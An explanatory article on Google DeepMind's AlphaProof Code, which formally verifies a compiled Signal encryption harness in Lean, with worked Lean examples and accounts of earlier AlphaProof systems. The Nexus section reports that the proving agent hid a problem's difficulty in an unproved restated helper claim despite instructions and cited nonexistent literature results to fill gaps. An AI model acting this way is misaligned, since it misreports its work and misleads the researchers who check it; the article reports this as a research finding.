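# AlphaProof Code: the AI agents and the Gemini model that verified Signal's encryption code

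## What Google DeepMind announced, and the ideas needed to follow it

AlphaProof Code is a framework of AI agents for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property rather than testing it on examples. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, announced it on 10 November 2026, together with a large body of machine-checked proof that the agents had written about libsignal, Signal's encryption library. Libsignal scrambles a message on one phone and unscrambles it on another.

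*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) is the short public account, published on the company's blog. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) is the technical account. Its nine authors, six at Google DeepMind and three elsewhere at Google, include both Kohli and Chaudhuri.

The agents verified a small command-line program, not all of Signal. The researchers built the program around libsignal because a library cannot run by itself, and the proofs are about its compiled form. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the work covers session setup and message exchange between two people, and leaves out other parts of libsignal. The team used the standard Rust compiler to compile libsignal version 0.105.4 and a companion library called spqr for Linux on 64-bit ARM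 processors, as VPNLab.io's editorial team (2026) reported in *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, puts the program's size at about 560 kilobytes, or 140,000 machine instructions. (The two figures agree, since each instruction on these processors takes four bytes.) The proofs are some 6.5 million lines long.

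DeepMind also released the material, so outsiders can rerun the check. Chaudhuri and colleagues link to the GitHub repository google-deepmind/code-verification. Some coverage links to the wrong repositories. For example, Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) links to alphaproof-nexus-results for the proofs and to formal-conjectures for the technical paper.

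### Proving and testing

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the right answers. This catches many mistakes, but a routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, roughly 3 followed by 38 zeros, and a test suite can cover only a tiny fraction of them. This is a problem for encryption code because attackers look for inputs that the testers did not think of.

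Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, about the company's own cryptographic library, points out that shipped code rarely looks like the clean algorithm in a standard. Programmers optimise it for particular processors, using bit manipulations and carefully structured loops, and one arithmetic slip or missing check can make a sound design insecure. Microsoft still considers testing and auditing essential, but not sufficient.

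A proof covers all inputs at once. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that it "rules out every bug or attack that would violate those properties". The guarantee is limited to the properties proved. For example, a proof about what an attacker can learn from messages on the network does not cover what the attacker can learn by timing the processor. VPNLab.io notes that the Signal proofs do not cover leaks through timing or power use.

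Most software has never been verified this way, mainly because of the cost. The proofs are long, and people used to write them by hand. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write the proofs and still needed 237,000 lines of proof material to cover 16,700 lines of program, about fourteen lines for every one.

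### Specification, proof and checker

The phrase "formally verified" covers three separate things. A specification is the exact mathematical statement of what the program must guarantee. A proof is the argument that the program meets the specification. A checker is software that goes through the proof and accepts or rejects it.

A formal proof has to be far more detailed than a proof in a mathematics journal. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but there are too many steps for that to be practical, so computers do it.

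AlphaProof Code uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant created by Leo de Moura, who is now at Amazon's cloud division, AWS (Lorica, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, 2026). The current version, Lean 4, came out in 2021. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) explains that Lean suits this kind of work because programs and proofs share one language and it has a deep library of existing mathematics. A small core called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Everything else in Lean, including the many tools that help people find proofs, is outside the kernel.

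A small example shows how the pieces fit. Take a program that reverses a list of numbers, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [3, 2, 1], and the claim that reversing a list twice returns the same list. In Lean it looks like this:

```lean
def rev : List Nat → List Nat
  | []      => []
  | x :: xs => rev xs ++ [x]

theorem rev_append (xs ys : List Nat) :
    rev (xs ++ ys) = rev ys ++ rev xs := by
  induction xs with
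  | nil => simp [rev]
  | cons x xs ih => simp [rev, ih]

theorem rev_rev (xs : List Nat) : rev (rev xs) = xs := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => rfl
  | cons x xs ih => simp [rev, rev_append, ih]
```

The first three lines are the program. Here `[]` is the empty list, `x :: xs` is a list that begins with `x` and continues with `xs`, and `++` joins two lists. The program returns the empty list unchanged. To reverse a longer list, it reverses everything after the first element and then puts the first element at the end.

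The specification is the line that begins `theorem rev_rev`, up to the `:=`. It means that for every list `xs` of natural numbers, applying `rev` twice gives back `xs`. The list can be any length, so this one line covers infinitely many cases.

The proof is what follows the word `by`. It works by induction. The `nil` line deals with the empty list. The `cons` line then shows that if the claim holds for some list `xs`, it also holds for that list with one more element `x` in front, and every list arises from the empty one in this way. The assumption about the shorter list goes by the name `ih`, for induction hypothesis. Written out, the step is:

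```
rev (rev (x :: xs)) = rev (rev xs ++ [x])         by the definition of rev
                    = rev [x] ++ rev (rev xs)     by rev_append
                    = [x] ++ xs                   by the definition and ih
                    = x :: xs
```

The second equality relies on the fact that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order. This helper fact, `rev_append`, is stated and proved separately in the middle of the file.

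The command `simp` tells Lean to search for a chain of simplifications, and Lean expands such commands into a complete proof. Lean's kernel then checks that proof. It accepts the theorem only if every step follows from a definition, an earlier theorem or a rule of logic, and the proof establishes exactly `rev (rev xs) = xs`. If a bug in `simp` produced a bad step, the kernel should reject the proof. The kernel checks an AI agent's proof in the same way, so nobody has to trust the agent.

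Errors in a proof therefore tend to be visible. If you delete `ih` from the last line, Lean reports that it cannot finish the proof. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) includes a screenshot of a short, failed Lean proof that no fraction squared equals 2. The statement at the top is fine, but Lean has underlined a later step in red.

Errors in a specification are harder to see. Suppose someone replaces `rev` with a program that returns its input unchanged. The claim `rev (rev xs) = xs` is still true, and the kernel will accept an even shorter proof of it than the one above, but the program no longer reverses anything. The proof is sound, but the specification is too weak to capture what its author intended. One remedy is to also require that `rev [x] = [x]` and that `rev_append` holds, since only a program that reverses its input satisfies both.

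The mathematician Kevin Buzzard turned this sort of worry into a checklist of four questions in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and Torres (2026) lists them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the claim in ordinary language? Does the file compile? Is the theorem it proves the advertised one? Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? The do-nothing `rev` fails only the first check. Later in November 2026, the Lean community ran corresponding checks on about 17 million lines of Lean that prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the approach works even for proofs too long for a human to read.

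When AI is used for verification, it matters who writes the specification. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), a paper on a verification agent called CryptoProver, points out that if the agent writes the specifications as well as the proofs, the checker's acceptance does not by itself establish that the agent proved the intended claim.

### Source code and machine code

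Most of libsignal is source code in Rust, a programming language that people can read but processors cannot run directly. A compiler first translates it into machine code, a long sequence of simple instructions such as "add these two registers" (small storage slots inside the processor) or "load eight bytes from this address". The instruction set here is AArch64, the 64-bit version of ARM.

The two forms can differ in ways that matter for a proof. In mathematics, the sum of two whole numbers has no upper limit, but the ordinary AArch64 addition instruction keeps only 64 bits of the sum and drops the rest.

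Verification can start from either form, and Ho and colleagues start from the source. Their tool, Aeneas, translates Rust code into a mathematical model in Lean. Rust has strict rules about which part of a program may change which piece of memory, so proofs about the model avoid most of the tedious reasoning about memory addresses and are much easier. But these proofs are about the source code, so anyone relying on them for the running program also has to trust the translation into Lean and the compiler.

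AlphaProof Code starts from the machine code, so its proofs do not depend on trusting the compiler. If the compiler had introduced a mistake that broke one of the proved properties, the proof would fail. Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, give the same reason for low-level verification in cryptography generally, and add that proofs about a realistic model of a machine are hard. They require a machine-code semantics, which is a mathematical description of what each processor instruction does, and must work through the program at that level of detail. AlphaProof Code's result also applies only to one compiled file, and Antipov rightly warns against extending it to other platforms and versions.

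Other researchers had already worked on machine code. In a doctoral thesis at Saarland University, Nasrabadi (2025) presented CryptoBap, a framework for verifying security properties directly on the machine code of protocol implementations, including for ARM processors. Chaudhuri and colleagues make a more specific claim, that theirs are the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of an implementation in wide use. The claim to be first depends mostly on the qualifiers "unmodified" and "in wide use".

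### What libsignal does for two people

Suppose Alice wants to write to Bob, but they have never met and his phone is off. Their messages will pass through a server that neither wants to trust with the contents, so they need a shared secret key.

Libsignal first runs a handshake called PQXDH. Bob's phone has already left some public keys, which anyone may see, on the server. Alice's phone fetches them and combines them with its own secrets to compute a key, then sends Bob a first message along with the public values he needs. When Bob's phone comes back online, it combines those values with its own secrets to compute the same key. Someone who watched the whole exchange should not be able to compute it. PQ stands for "post-quantum". The older part of the calculation depends on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve, so the handshake mixes in a second secret from a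 method designed to resist such computers.

After that, the phones use the Triple Ratchet, named after a mechanism that turns only one way. Each message gets a fresh key, and the phones discard the old ones, so someone who steals today's keys cannot work backwards to yesterday's messages. The phones also exchange new secrets from time to time and mix them in, so a conversation can become private again after a theft. Signal's older design, the Double Ratchet, did this with conventional cryptography. The spqr library supplies the third ratchet, which adds post-quantum secrets.

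Cryptographers have studied this design for years. Newzroom dot Africa mentions a 2016 analysis by Cohn-Gordon and colleagues that proved properties of the Signal protocol's design. But a program can depart from its design. It might keep a key it should have erased or skip a check on an incoming public key, and a proof about the design would still be true.

### The parts of the framework

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe AlphaProof Code as a combination of three parts, each of which roughly corresponds to a part of the list example. The first is the specification agent, an AI agent that drafts specifications in Lean under human guidance. These specifications correspond to the line `rev (rev xs) = xs`, but they state what an attacker can and cannot do to a conversation. The second is a formal semantics of AArch64, which corresponds to the definition of `rev` because it defines what the program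 computes, instruction by instruction. The third is a team of prover agents that autonomously write everything that comes after `by`. A component called the gatekeeper ensures that the framework accepts their work only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification.

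## The earlier AlphaProof systems and the Gemini model behind the new agents

Google DeepMind has used the name AlphaProof for three systems that work differently. AlphaProof, from 2024, is a specialised neural network that learned to find Lean proofs by trial and error. AlphaProof Nexus, from May 2026, puts a general-purpose language model in a loop with Lean to work on unsolved mathematical problems. AlphaProof Code came out less than six months after Nexus, and four of its nine authors (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo, Kovsharov and Kohli) had also worked on Nexus.

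### AlphaProof

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. The position is the list of goals that still need a proof, and a move is a tactic, one of the short commands that make up a Lean proof. AlphaProof wins when no goals are left. In the reversed-list example, the tactic `induction xs` replaces a single goal with two, one for the empty list and one for a longer list. The tactic `rfl` then closes the goal for the empty list.

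A neural network with about 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how far each partial proof is from completion. A search procedure uses these estimates to decide which sequences of tactics to explore, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with chess moves. Lean checks every step, so any sequence that completes the proof is valid.

AlphaProof's network trained first on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Then, during reinforcement learning, AlphaProof tried to prove one statement after another, and the training strengthened the choices that had led to proofs.

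This last stage needs far more statements in Lean than people had written, so DeepMind had another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, translate about a million problems from ordinary language. It produced many versions of each, about 80 million formal statements in all. Some mistranslation does little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The main training run took roughly 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running a thousand of Google's AI chips for 80 days.

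AlphaProof became known through Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. People first translated its six problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof then solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. They took up to three days on some problems, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

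*Nature* published the method in November 2025. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press summary of the paper, explains that working in a formal language is appealing because the reasoning of ordinary language models is difficult to verify.

AlphaProof solves more problems when given more computing time, but the gain varies by subject. On past olympiad problems in number theory, its success rate rose from 39% with two TPU-minutes per problem to 76% with 500 TPU-days. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, it rose only from 11% to 20%. In the longest runs, AlphaProof generated variations on each problem and continued training on them to adapt itself to that problem.

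AlphaProof is also weaker on unfamiliar definitions. This is a small handicap in an olympiad, where the problems use standard concepts, but it would be a larger one for libsignal, because a proof about compiled code uses many definitions that are not in Mathlib, such as the effect of each processor instruction or the layout of a message in memory.

### AlphaProof Nexus

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) built AlphaProof Nexus around Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose language model. The system, described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, does not need a specially trained prover.

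The user supplies a Lean file that contains the theorem, with the word `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean accepts `sorry` as a temporary placeholder so that people can check the rest of an unfinished file. The user also marks the parts of the file that the agent may change. These parts normally exclude the theorem's statement, so the agent cannot make its task easier by rewriting the statement.

The agent then works on what Tsoukalas and colleagues call a proof sketch, a Lean file that compiles but may still contain gaps. For the reversed list, a sketch might look like this halfway through:

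```lean
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
theorem rev_append (xs ys : List Nat) :
    rev (xs ++ ys) = rev ys ++ rev xs := by
  sorry
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

theorem rev_rev (xs : List Nat) : rev (rev xs) = xs := by
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
  induction xs with
  | nil => rfl
  | cons x xs ih => simp [rev, rev_append, ih]
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

Here the agent has worked out that the theorem follows from a helper fact about joined lists, which it has left to prove later. Lean confirms that the main argument works if the helper fact is true. The proof will be complete once the one remaining `sorry` is gone.

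The simplest Nexus agent consists of several subagents that share nothing with each other. Each subagent reasons about the problem, edits the sketch and has Lean compile it. If Lean reports an error, the model receives the error message and tries again. If a session ends with gaps in the sketch, the subagent adds a comment on what it has learned, and the next session starts from there. Programmers call this pattern a "Ralph loop", after a blog post by the software developer Geoffrey Huntley.

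Tsoukalas and colleagues extended this basic agent in two ways. One extension lets it call the original AlphaProof to fill a gap. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a report that it failed. A proof goes straight into the sketch, while a disproof shows the model that the statement it was trying to prove is false.

The other extension is an evolutionary search, in which subagents put their sketches into a shared database and build on each other's. Evolutionary methods need a way to identify which failed attempts are promising, but Lean only distinguishes finished proofs from unfinished ones. So a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The results are converted into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and these help determine which sketch to develop next.

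The two extensions give four designs:

| Agent | Can call AlphaProof | Shares sketches in a database | Attempts per problem when compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | No | 100, with one subagent each |
| Basic with AlphaProof | Yes | No | 100, with one subagent each |
| Evolutionary | No | Yes | 10, with ten subagents each |
| Full-featured | Yes | Yes | 10, with ten subagents each |

One problem it solved shows how the parts work together. Paul Erdős, the Hungarian mathematician who left behind hundreds of open problems, considered all the sums of two whole numbers, one written with only 0s and 1s in base 3 and the other with only 0s and 1s in base 4. He asked whether these sums make up a positive share of all whole numbers.

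Powers of 3 and 4 sometimes nearly coincide, as 243 and 256 do. Below 243, the largest number in the base-3 set is 121 and the largest in the base-4 set is 85, so no sum falls in the range from 207 to 242. Similar gaps appear wherever the powers nearly coincide. The agent used these gaps to prove that the sums have lower density zero, which means that for some increasingly large values of N, the sums' share of the numbers up to N approaches zero.

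In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, the language model reasoned for about five minutes, answered no, and wrote a proof sketch with four unproved steps. AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes but could not prove the fourth, which contained most of the difficulty. The model then split that step into smaller claims about nearly equal powers and the gaps around them. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved the rest in under three minutes.

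### What Nexus solved

The team ran the full-featured agent on 353 Erdős problems that volunteers and researchers had already written in Lean. It solved nine (2.5%), including two that had been open for 56 years. Each solved problem cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the money spent on the 344 it did not solve.

The team also tried the agent on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and it proved 44 of them. Nobody had written these conjectures in Lean, so Gemini translated them. To catch bad translations, the researchers required the agent to first prove that each formal definition produced the sequence's known opening terms. (Requiring `rev [x] = [x]` in the list example serves the same purpose.) They then reviewed the proved conjectures by hand and counted only the 44 that passed.

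These precautions were necessary because the agent sometimes correctly proved a statement that didn't match the intended problem. The original wording of two of the Erdős problems used "density" without specifying which of several meanings it had. The researchers realised that the intended meaning was different only after the agent had proved the versions in the file. They corrected the statements, and the agent solved those too. For a problem posed by the mathematician Ben Green, the agent settled a version for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones.

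Unfinished sketches had other faults. The agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper claim that restated the theorem in slightly different words, then left that claim as a `sorry`, even when instructed not to. It also left gaps with a note that the missing fact was an established result in the literature, but when the researchers looked, no such result existed. A human reader could miss either fault in a long argument, but Lean treats any proof containing a `sorry` as unfinished, regardless of the accompanying comment.

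### What AlphaProof Code adds

Nexus starts from a theorem in Lean and a library of definitions that mathematicians have built up over years. Neither existed for the compiled libsignal program, so AlphaProof Code adds the specification agent and the formal model of AArch64. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust, whereas an Erdős problem can usually be stated in a few lines.

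The provers also work differently. In Nexus, every subagent tries to prove the same theorem, and only one needs to succeed. A proof of 6.5 million lines is too large for one agent to write in one go, so AlphaProof Code divides the work among a team. The gatekeeper differs less from Nexus, which already had a validator that checked whether the finished proof compiled and whether the agent had made a forbidden change to the statement.

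In the abstract of their write-up, Chaudhuri and colleagues describe "a team of autonomous prover agents" and do not mention AlphaProof's trained network or its search through a tree of moves. DeepMind credits a Gemini model with the proofs. The agents could still call AlphaProof as a tool, as two of the four Nexus agents did. But the shared name is weak evidence that they do, since the basic Nexus agent worked without AlphaProof.

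The usual approach is now to run a general model in a loop with a proof checker. Aarhus University, whose mathematician Gergely Bérczi worked on Nexus, describes the strongest current systems for research mathematics as typically "agentic harnesses built on frontier base LLMs". A harness is the software around a language model that gives it tools, feeds results back to it and controls what it does next. In this respect, AlphaProof Code is closer to Nexus than to the system that won the silver medal.

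### Gemini Carbon

Kohli and Chaudhuri write that Gemini Carbon produced the proofs and a mix of models produced the specifications, so Carbon's abilities explain at most the proofs.

"Gemini Carbon" is very probably Gemini 4 Carbon, since the names match and Google unveiled that model on 28 October 2026, thirteen days before the Signal announcement. The team may have used an earlier internal version, because large projects like this one usually start well before a model's public debut.

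Levytam (2026), in *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking*, reported that Google initially limited access to Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cyber defenders, people who protect computer systems from attack. Google probably did this because a model that is good at analysing software can also help someone break into it. Verification is one of the model's defensive uses, and compiled encryption code is especially demanding to verify.

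Carbon scored 59 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm. Levytam notes that this put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Carbon also scored nine points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026). Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November, too late to have been the publicly released model behind the Signal proofs.

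The index combines results from many tests into one number, so it is only a rough guide to how well Carbon writes Lean. Proving things about machine code requires an unusual mix of skills, because the model has to follow long stretches of low-level code, find the mathematical fact that each stretch relies on, and write all of this in Lean, where one wrong name stops the file from compiling. Carbon's nine-point lead over Argon suggests that it is better at this work, but doesn't show by how much.

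### The model and the framework

DeepMind's result might be due mainly to a stronger model or mainly to the software that organised the model's work. If the model was the main reason, other teams could expect similar results from a simple loop with a comparable model; otherwise, they would first have to build something like AlphaProof Code.

Tsoukalas and colleagues tested this question with Nexus by trying simpler agents on the nine Erdős problems that the full-featured agent had solved. The basic agent, with no AlphaProof and no evolutionary search, solved all nine. Versions of the same agent on smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved none. AlphaProof on its own, using its tree search, also solved none.

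The extra machinery mainly affected cost. The researchers plotted success against cost for six of the nine problems. On four of them, the basic agent did about as well with AlphaProof as without it, and on the other two AlphaProof made it more efficient. The full-featured agent was two to five times cheaper than the simpler designs on two problems, including the one about sums in base 3 and base 4, and roughly half as cost-efficient on the remaining four. Including the cost of running AlphaProof, about $60 per problem, barely changes these comparisons.

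Solving these problems required a strong model but not an elaborate framework. This surprised the researchers, who had chosen the full-featured agent for the large run because simple loops had done poorly on competition problems. They attribute the change to better language models combined with the value of Lean's feedback, and they expect the full-featured agent's remaining advantage to shrink as models improve.

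The experiment covered only nine problems, all of which the full-featured agent had already solved, so the basic agent could at best equal its total. Nobody knows how many of the 353 problems the basic agent would have solved if it had been run first. The results also vary a lot between runs, and the researchers had only ten attempts per problem for the two evolutionary designs.

Every Nexus agent also had Lean's error messages, so the comparison does not show how well the model would have done without them. Other work suggests that it would have done much worse. *LEAP* (2026) presents a software framework around general-purpose models that raised their success rate on *Lean-IMO-Bench*, a set of olympiad problems written in Lean, from under 10% to 70%.

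The two findings are compatible if most of the gain comes from a few basic features. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*. They built a deliberately simple agent that can revise a proof repeatedly, search Lean's library and manage how much text the model keeps in view. It performed competitively with far more complicated systems at a fraction of their cost. This suggests that a model gains a lot from checking its work and trying again, and less from further additions to the agent.

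It is less clear that the same holds for libsignal. An Erdős problem is short to state but needs a good idea to solve, so a hundred independent attempts give a hundred chances of finding one. Independent attempts are much less useful when the proof runs to millions of lines. Organisation matters more here than it did in Nexus, because agents have to agree on how to divide the job, state the results that other agents will rely on, and avoid proving the same fact several times. If one agent states a helper fact incorrectly, the work built on it may have to be redone.

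However, much of a proof about machine code is probably routine, since most instructions move or combine numbers in predictable ways. A weaker model in the same framework might complete much of it and fail only on the hard parts. In that case, Carbon's contribution would be finishing the proof, perhaps quickly, rather than making the project possible at all.

Two further experiments would help separate these possibilities. One is to run AlphaProof Code's provers on an older model, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, with everything else unchanged. The other is to give Carbon the same specifications and the same model of the processor, but run it in a simple loop like the basic Nexus agent's. The write-up by Chaudhuri and colleagues has no section on such a comparison, so the best evidence about the effects of the model and the framework still comes from Nexus, which used an older model on a different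 task.

Outsiders need only Lean to recheck the published proofs, but generating them again is harder while access to Carbon is restricted. anoni.net's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* (2026) found no reproduction by other researchers as of 14 November, though that was only four days after the announcement. A team with a different strong model could remove the proofs from DeepMind's published Lean files and see how many its agents can restore.

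## Writing down what "secure" means: the specification agent and the model of the processor

Before the prover agents could begin, they needed both the specification agent's statements of what it means for a Signal conversation to be secure and the AArch64 semantics, which describes what the compiled program does. Lean's kernel does not check that either is correct, so it can accept the proofs even if a statement leaves out something important or the semantics describes an instruction incorrectly.

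### A sorting program that sorts nothing

The standard example of a weak specification is about sorting. Suppose someone wants a program that puts a list of numbers in ascending order, and specifies only that the output is in order. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. In Lean:

```lean
def InOrder : List Nat → Prop
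  | []             => True
  | [_]            => True
  | x :: y :: rest => x ≤ y ∧ InOrder (y :: rest)

def emptySort (_xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem emptySort_inOrder (xs : List Nat) :
    InOrder (emptySort xs) := by
  simp [emptySort, InOrder]
```

`InOrder` holds for the empty list and for any list with one element. A longer list is in order if its first element is no larger than its second and everything from the second element onwards is in order. Lean accepts the one-line proof that the output of the program, `emptySort`, is always in order.

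An obvious repair is to require that the output also contain the same numbers as the input. But if nobody counts repeats, a program that turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] still passes. Every number has to occur as often in the output as in the input:

```lean
∀ n, (sort xs).count n = xs.count n
```

Together with `InOrder`, this allows only one output for each input.

Security specifications can go wrong in the same way, and the mistake is harder to spot. A messaging program that never sends anything keeps every message secret, so a secrecy theorem alone does not show that the program works. A theorem about an attacker who can only listen is much weaker than one about an attacker who can also alter messages, though the two may look similar. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, it holds for every program, including broken ones.

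The proving agents' difficulties reveal only some of these mistakes. If a specification requires too much, the statement is false, so the agents get stuck or find a counterexample, and someone can investigate. If it requires too little, the proof gets easier, and the mistake can go unnoticed.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck in verification moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They discuss Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic and had an AI model formalise one of the company's software kits in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and like the method for finding them, but they object that a run like this does not establish whether the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its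 own model and specification.

### From security goals to Lean statements

In *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, Schneier (2026) reproduces DeepMind's summary of how the team wrote the specifications. Researchers "collaborated with a mix of models" to translate Signal's security goals into mathematics, and human experts reviewed every specification. So the models helped draft the Lean, but people guided the drafting and made the final decision on each statement.

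Post-compromise security means that a conversation becomes private again after someone steals secrets from it. A formal definition must also specify what the thief took and whether the thief can keep tampering with messages afterwards. If the thief can still tamper and holds all of Alice's current secrets, the thief can impersonate her when the phones next exchange new secrets, and supply secrets of the thief's own choosing. Signal's protocol cannot recover from that by itself, so a theorem guaranteeing recovery in every case would be false.

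The specifications settle both points. According to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena*, the attacker controls the network and the servers, and may steal long-term keys or one party's entire state. After such a theft, privacy returns as long as the attacker does not actively interfere at the next key update. Assuming an attacker this strong is useful because a theorem that holds against it also holds against weaker ones.

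Other choices make the theorems narrower. The machine-code theorems assume that each person uses a single device, although many people link Signal on a laptop to their phone. They also assume that Alice and Bob start with each other's identity keys, the long-term public keys that identify them. If an attacker tricks Alice into accepting a false key for Bob at first contact, the theorems do not apply. Both assumptions are reasonable for a first proof, but readers would not guess them from the phrase "formally verified" alone.

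The team had existing goals to work from. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the work partly built on earlier verification of Signal done without AI, and cryptographers have spent years defining properties such as forward secrecy. Most software has nothing comparable, so a team verifying a calendar app or a payroll system would first have to work out what "correct" means for it, and its members might disagree.

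Even with a clear goal to translate, AI models make mistakes that Lean does not catch. In *AIProver*, Ganesh (2026) tested how well AI systems translate theorems and their proofs into Lean without changing the meaning. Two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, scored 41.9% and 34.1%. With Ganesh's AIProver as an add-on, which checks meaning as well as whether the file compiles, they scored 79.8% and 62.4%. These rates do not carry over to Signal, because the tests used mathematics and theoretical computer science, and DeepMind's agent had experts guiding it. They still make it hard to justify skipping the human review.

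That review covered about 18,000 lines of specifications and definitions, or 360 pages at 50 lines a page, and a reviewer has to ask what each definition fails to rule out. Reviewers can miss things in that much text, so other checks are useful. After the provers had finished, agents audited the result and pointed the experts to about 1% of the codebase for a second look. The team also put two old vulnerabilities back into a copy of the code, and the agents proved both versions insecure. This second check is more informative about weak specifications, because the broken programs might also have satisfied security statements as weak as "the output is in order".

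### The program that the team compiled

The proofs are about one executable file for 64-bit ARM Linux, which combines the small command-line program with libsignal 0.105.4 and the spqr library. A library has no starting point, no way to pass messages in and out, and no set order for calling its functions, so the command-line program supplies these. Programmers call such a wrapper a harness, and this one let the team leave libsignal's code unmodified.

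The Signal apps do not use this harness. They have their own code for storing keys, showing messages and calling libsignal, and a mistake there could expose a conversation even if every theorem about the harness is true. VPNLab.io reports that the team did not verify the Android and iOS apps directly, and expects the results to apply to them only if they run the protocol code unchanged.

The "unchanged" condition is demanding because the same Rust source can compile to different machine code when the operating system, compiler version or settings differ. If Signal's phone apps contain the same source but different machine code, anyone applying the theorems to them again has to trust the compiler, at least to preserve the relevant behaviour in both builds.

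### What each instruction does

The toy version of a processor semantics below has two registers and two instructions, and is only an illustration:

```lean
structure Machine where
  x0 : BitVec 64
  x1 : BitVec 64

inductive Instr where
  | copyX0ToX1
  | addX1ToX0

def step (m : Machine) : Instr → Machine
  | .copyX0ToX1 => { m with x1 := m.x0 }
  | .addX1ToX0  => { m with x0 := m.x0 + m.x1 }

def run (m : Machine) (program : List Instr) : Machine :=
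  program.foldl step m

theorem doubles (m : Machine) :
    (run m [.copyX0ToX1, .addX1ToX0]).x0 = m.x0 + m.x0 := by
  rfl
```

`Machine` describes the state of the processor, here two 64-bit registers. `step` gives the state after one instruction, and `run` applies a list of instructions in order. If `x0` starts at 5, the first instruction copies 5 into `x1` and the second adds that copy to `x0`, making it 10. The theorem `doubles` covers every possible starting value.

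The `+` in this theorem is the processor's 64-bit addition, so if `x0` starts at 2^63, the result is 0. A specification that required the result to be twice the original number in ordinary arithmetic would therefore be false for this program. Details like this come up constantly in proofs about machine code.

A model of the real instruction set follows the same plan but covers much more. It has to represent AArch64's 31 general-purpose registers, the flags that record the outcome of comparisons, and memory. It also has to track which instruction comes next, since a program can jump. Finally, it has to translate bytes into instructions. For example, the file stores the instruction that adds X1 to X0 as the four bytes 00 00 01 8B, which the model must recognize as "add".

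The bytes also connect a theorem to a particular program. A compiled file is a long list of bytes, which Lean can store as a definition, much as it stores the two-instruction program above. A theorem can then be about every run of that file. For Signal, the theorem also has to include two people's copies of the program and an attacker who decides which messages arrive.

The proofs rely on specifications of how the underlying cryptographic functions should behave, rather than following every instruction in their code. They would therefore not reveal an arithmetic error in the code of one of these functions. Microsoft verifies this kind of code in its SymCrypt library, so the two efforts cover different layers of different products.

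DeepMind's semantics is about 8,000 lines long. Arm's manual for the architecture has more than ten thousand pages, so the semantics almost certainly describes only part of what the processor can do. That may be enough, because a proof only needs to cover the instructions that the program can reach.

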